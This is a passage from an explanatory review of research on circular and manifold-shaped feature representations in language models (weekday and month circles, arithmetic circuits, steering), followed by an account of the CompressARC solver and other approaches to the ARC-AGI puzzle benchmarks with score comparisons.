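Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. There may be few to find, the clustering may miss them, or most may have more than two dimensions. Their definitions are purely statistical, so they describe how the points are distributed and not how the model uses them.

Later work has added more examples. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) tests which of several candidate shapes best fits a set of hidden states. For each shape, the method finds the linear projection that best reproduces the expected distances between points, then measures the error on new data. In prompts that mention three people and three dates, a circle fitted the dates best in all three main models. When the question was about the season instead,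 separate clusters fitted best. Adding noise to the subspaces the method found made the models reason worse, while the same amount of noise elsewhere made almost no difference.

The method can only compare shapes that someone has thought of, and the scores are often close. It therefore shows that more concepts have a geometric structure, but not how many such features a model contains. Tiblias and colleagues also describe the twentieth-century years as U-shaped, which is easier to explain than a closed circle because 1900 and 1999 aren't neighbours.

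Modell and colleagues (2025) formally defined these curved features, known as feature manifolds, and studied how they arise. Other researchers have since shown that a circular arrangement can result from correlations in the training data. A model might therefore have a circle for the days of the week without using it for arithmetic.

### How one model adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers instead of rotating the circle. For "six months after August", it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. They located the addition at layer 18, where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. They could not reliably detect a circle for the answer at that layer, and the circle appeared only around layers 22 to 25.

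The strongest evidence comes from swapping the relevant part of the model's hidden state between tasks. When the researchers took this part from "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Swaps into month questions worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Inserting the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14 or, oddly, 114. Swaps into addition problems gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced the name of a month.

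The model does use circles to do the addition, but they are the ones it uses for ordinary decimal arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), among others, had found that language models represent a number by its position on several circles at once. For example, a circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and one with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, that compute sums in this form for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

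These results are compatible with the patching experiments, because moving the starting day on its circle would also change the number that goes into the sum. But they weaken the claim by Engels and colleagues that the day and month circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circles represent the input and the output, but the calculation between them takes another form. Engels and colleagues tested the closely related Llama 3 8B and had already found, using explanation via regression, that its hidden states record whether the number of the answer month is odd or even, which fits the decimal account. Mistral 7B may work differently.

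### Is there anything between the days?

If the circle represents time, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also represent times. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where describing the time as "very early" on a given day moved the point towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, drew a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average hidden states for the seven days of the week. They then steered the model by moving its hidden state along the curve. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. When they steered in a straight line, as most methods do, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent. The shape of the curve is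 therefore useful for controlling the model, at least at the late layer where they intervened.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the smoothness depends on that choice of layer. When they steered the same model at layer 2, its behaviour hardly changed near each day and then changed rapidly in between, like a series of steps. They also tested what the gaps might represent:

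- **Time of day.** Clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.
- **Uncertainty.** A sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the point inwards along the line for one of the days, and not across the gap.
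- **Ordinary text.** In excerpts from the web, the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, the points formed seven separate clusters.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven distinct states arranged in a circle. This is a problem for the original definition, because if each day lies on its own line and the space between the lines is empty, the weekday feature is strictly a mixture, like the breeds of dog, and therefore reducible. That would also help explain its high mixture score.

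The question isn't settled. Mistral 7B places "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, which suggests that the gaps between days may not be completely empty. The new experiments focus on the names of the seven days, which are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

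## Can a network solve ARC-AGI puzzles with no pretraining?

The methods described so far look for simple structure inside trained networks. With CompressARC, Liao and Gu make simplicity the goal of training. The system solves a visual puzzle by looking for a short description of it. It starts from random weights, with no pretraining on other data.

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver gets another input and must produce the matching output. In one puzzle, the rule is to shrink the large object and give it the colour of the scattered dots. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't prepare for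 a particular one. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the puzzles require only basic concepts that children typically acquire before age four, such as objects and simple arithmetic.

### From a short program to a loss

Liao and Gu start from the ideal of finding the shortest program that prints every puzzle in the benchmark, although nobody could carry out that search. The program must reproduce the known grids exactly but can fill in the missing answers with anything. Suppose the rule in one puzzle turns every blue cell red. A program that applies this rule to every input grid is shorter than one that makes an exception for the grid whose answer is missing. The shortest program is therefore likely to print the right answer.

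Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so the researchers replace the search with something that gradient descent can do:

1. They fix the form of the program. It draws a set of random numbers, z, from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A neural network turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell, and the program draws the colours from those probabilities.
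2. They make the colours come out right by choosing a seed, the starting number that determines what a random number generator produces. If the network gives the known grids a total probability of p, about one seed in 1/p prints them correctly, and writing down that seed takes about −log₂ p bits. The missing grid adds nothing to this cost, because any colours will do.
3. They choose another seed for z, so that z can carry information about the puzzle. This seed should produce values that look like draws from a normal distribution with means μ and variances Σ, which are specific to the puzzle. Its expected length is close to the KL divergence between that distribution and the standard one.
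4. They leave out the search for the seeds, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the KL divergence. CompressARC draws z directly from the puzzle's own distribution and adds up the lengths that the seeds would have had.

The result is a loss with two terms:

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) − log p(known grids)

Both terms change smoothly with μ, Σ and the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust all three. The KL term controls complexity, as the penalty did in the hypernetwork. CompressARC estimates the length of the compressed program and reads off the missing grid without ever writing the program out.

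Some invented numbers show how the terms trade off. If the network guesses uniformly among ten colours, encoding 100 cells takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. If it gives the correct colour of each cell a probability of 99.9%, encoding them takes only about 0.14 bits, but it may need information from z to do that. Moving one number in z from the standard distribution to mean μ and standard deviation σ adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this is 6.3 nats, or about 9.1 bits. If that one number were enough to predict the cells, the total would be about 9.2 bits instead of 332.

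In practice, Liao and Gu multiply the reconstruction term by ten. The number in the illustration would then be worth including if it reduced the reconstruction term by more than 0.91 bits. Because of this weighting, the system learns to reproduce the known grids within about 20 steps, then simplifies z for the rest of training.

### Symmetries in the network

An ARC puzzle stays essentially the same if someone swaps two colours throughout, reorders the examples, or rotates all the grids. Liao and Gu build these symmetries into the network, so that changing z in one of these ways changes the output in the same way. As a result, the network treats all colours alike unless z contains information distinguishing them. That information adds to the KL term, so training tends to keep it only when the puzzle needs it. Black is an exception to the colour symmetry because it is usually the background.

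The network also stores its data in an unusual form, as 18 tables of different shapes. One table has an entry for every combination of example, colour, row and column, so it can hold complete grids. Another has an entry only for each combination of colour and direction. A rule that assigns a colour to each direction fits into this smaller table and takes few bits.

Most of the layers perform operations chosen for grids. They pass averages between tables, shift a grid by one cell, or carry the largest value found so far along a row, column or diagonal, which moves information across long distances. These operations have no weights. Most of the network's 76,000 weights determine each operation's input and where its output goes.

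For each puzzle, CompressARC trains a new network for 2,000 steps and records the answers it produces during training. Its two final guesses are the answers that came up most often, with confident answers counting more and answers from the first 150 steps counting for almost nothing.

### How it solves one puzzle

In a puzzle that the researchers call "Color the Boxes", light blue lines divide the input into nine boxes. In the output, the corner boxes are black and the centre is magenta. The other boxes are red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. The network's answer improves in stages:

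| Training steps | Answer at that stage |
|---|---|
| 50 | The light blue lines are in place, but the other colours are undecided |
| 150 | Neighbouring cells tend to have the same colour |
| 200 | Larger areas of colour stop at the lines, and the corners are black |
| 350 | The side boxes have the right colours, with untidy edges and a hint of magenta in the centre |
| 1,500 | The answer is correct except for occasional errors, which the vote removes |

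By the end, only four of the 18 tables in z still contain information, and Liao and Gu could interpret all of them. One gives the rows of the horizontal lines in each example, and another gives the columns of the vertical lines. The third matches the four side colours to directions. The fourth singles out magenta and light blue, the colours of the centre and the lines. Together, the four tables are close to how a person would describe the puzzle.

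The tables contain the facts needed for the solution, but the procedure for using them is in the weights, which the researchers did not decode. In another solved puzzle, where the task is to fill in the smallest rectangle around a shape, they could not tell how the network found the rectangle's edges.

The process also depends on luck. In some repeat runs of "Color the Boxes", one of the four tables lost all its information, and the answer was then usually wrong. The researchers have never seen a table recover from this.

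### Results and failures

The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if the size of the grid and the colour of every cell are correct. CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 training puzzles, which are easier. The average person solves 76.2% of the training puzzles. CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the contest based on the benchmark, awarded the paper third place and $5,000, and lists CompressARC's score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 as about 4%.

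The score depends a good deal on how many guesses the solver gets:

| Guesses allowed | Training puzzles solved | Evaluation puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.25% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 34.75% | 20% |
| 10 | 41.5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 52.75% | 33.75% |

For many unsolved puzzles, then, the network produces the right answer during training but not often enough for it to win the vote. Longer training probably wouldn't fix this, because the evaluation score with two guesses was 21.5% after 1,500 steps, slightly higher than at the end.

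CompressARC can fill in missing areas, crop grids, connect dots with lines and move shapes a short way. It can't count, copy or rotate shapes, repeat an operation many times, tell whether a shape is connected, or simulate an agent's behaviour. It often solves part of a puzzle that it can't finish. In one puzzle that requires extending a pattern from the edge to the middle, it continued the pattern correctly for a short distance and then guessed.

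### Does compression do the work?

Liao and Gu present CompressARC as evidence that compression can produce intelligent behaviour without pretraining. However, its abilities closely match the layers they designed. They believe each ability comes from particular layers, which they built for that purpose. The shift layer, for example, suits short movements. CompressARC can't copy shapes, and it has no layer for doing so. They tried to add one, but it didn't work well enough on real puzzles, although it worked on toy ones. They also used the training puzzles to guide the design, so their knowledge of the benchmark shaped the network even though it never trained on those puzzles.

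The researchers acknowledge that the architecture is "heavily engineered" but argue that this can shorten the program overall. The program includes the architecture only once but includes seeds for every puzzle, so a more elaborate architecture makes the program shorter if it shortens enough seeds. They also stress that the system generalises from as few as two examples. The benchmark assumes some basic knowledge, and building it in is arguably no more of a shortcut than learning it from other data.

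The argument from program length is incomplete because the program must also contain a separate set of weights for each puzzle, and the loss does not count them, an omission Liao and Gu call "somewhat reckless". Six grids of 100 cells take about 2,000 bits to write out uncompressed. Even at one bit each, 76,000 weights would take 38 times as much space. Storing the weights imprecisely might take far fewer bits, but the paper gives no total.

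The weights may also memorise parts of the puzzle. In the rectangle puzzle, the table describing individual cells lost most of its information between steps 600 and 1,000, but the answer didn't change. The researchers think the network had memorised that information in its weights. They suggest sharing one set of weights across all the puzzles, which would leave less room for memorising. They did not try this because it would have slowed their research.

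The paper reports no experiment that separates the effect of CompressARC's compression loss from that of its special architecture, such as removing only the KL penalty or removing the special layers one at a time. The closest comparison is with a U-Net, a standard image network, which the researchers also trained on one puzzle at a time. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles, automatically scoring zero on those whose input and output grids differed in size. This shows that ordinary training on a single puzzle hardly works, but because the U-Net lacks both the compression loss and the special architecture, the comparison doesn't show which of the two makes the difference.

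The results therefore support the claim that a few examples can be enough to train a network from scratch if its design already contains the right concepts, and that a penalty on information is at least compatible with doing this well. This is narrower than the claim about compression alone.

### Compression by searching for programs

Other researchers had applied description length to ARC before CompressARC, but without neural networks. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) describes a solver that builds explicit models of the grids. It looks for the model M that minimises L(M) + L(D | M), the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it. For one puzzle, the solution increased the length of the model from 18 to 127 but reduced the length of the data from 12,359 to 1,711. The model predicted the output grids fully from the inputs, so the output grids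 needed no further information. A later version, *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023), uses the same two-part measure.

This approach counts the length of the model, which CompressARC leaves out, and it produces a model that people can read. But it has to search among separate candidates, while CompressARC can follow a gradient. Both depend on people to choose suitable building blocks.

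The search-based approach remains competitive. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, which uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress the puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, about three times CompressARC's reported score there, and needed only 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Case and Danger treat compression as one of three ingredients, alongside search and pattern-matching. Pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search, so AlexNot also relies on human design.

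Liao and Gu's comparison includes an even simpler method, a brute-force search over rules, which scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles and also used no training data. CompressARC therefore stands out as a neural network that learns from a single puzzle, rather than as the highest-scoring method without training data.

### Comparison with methods that use more data

Several small networks get higher scores by training on many ARC puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), for example, trained on both the training and evaluation puzzles, without the test answers. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network of 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer, won first place in the 2025 paper awards. *ARC Prize 2025* groups both models with CompressARC as methods without pretraining, but HRM and TRM learn from many puzzles, not just the target.

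In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports a similar score from a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu and colleagues treat the puzzles as images. Their results show that building in knowledge about images helps even with more data. Placing the grids on a larger canvas, where training can move and resize them, added 11.5 percentage points to the accuracy of their model, VARC.

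The following scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little:

| Method | Data it learns from | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force rule search | None | 40% |
| U-Net | Target puzzle | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | Target puzzle | 20% |
| HRM, restricted version | Evaluation puzzles | 31% |
| HRM | Training and evaluation puzzles | 40.3% |
| Vakde's transformer | Training and evaluation puzzles | 44% |
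| TRM | Many ARC puzzles | 45% |
| VARC, one network | Many ARC puzzles | 54.5% |
| VARC, combined with a U-Net | Many ARC puzzles | 60.4% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026) | Internet-scale data | 95% |

Among the neural networks, scores generally rise with the amount of data, although the architectures also differ. The GPT-5.5 score, from LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI*, means that large language models have nearly solved the benchmark.

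Those models have probably seen a lot of ARC material. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a test in which the contest's organisers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or its colours. The model still referred to the numbers by the correct ARC colours in its reasoning. The organisers couldn't determine how much this familiarity raises scores, but it makes large models' scores poor evidence of whether they can learn a new kind of puzzle from a few examples, as CompressARC must.

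Progress on the later versions has also been fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with systems that run offline, and that the best reached 91.25%. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive environments whose rules and goals the solver has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserves its earlier reasoning between requests.
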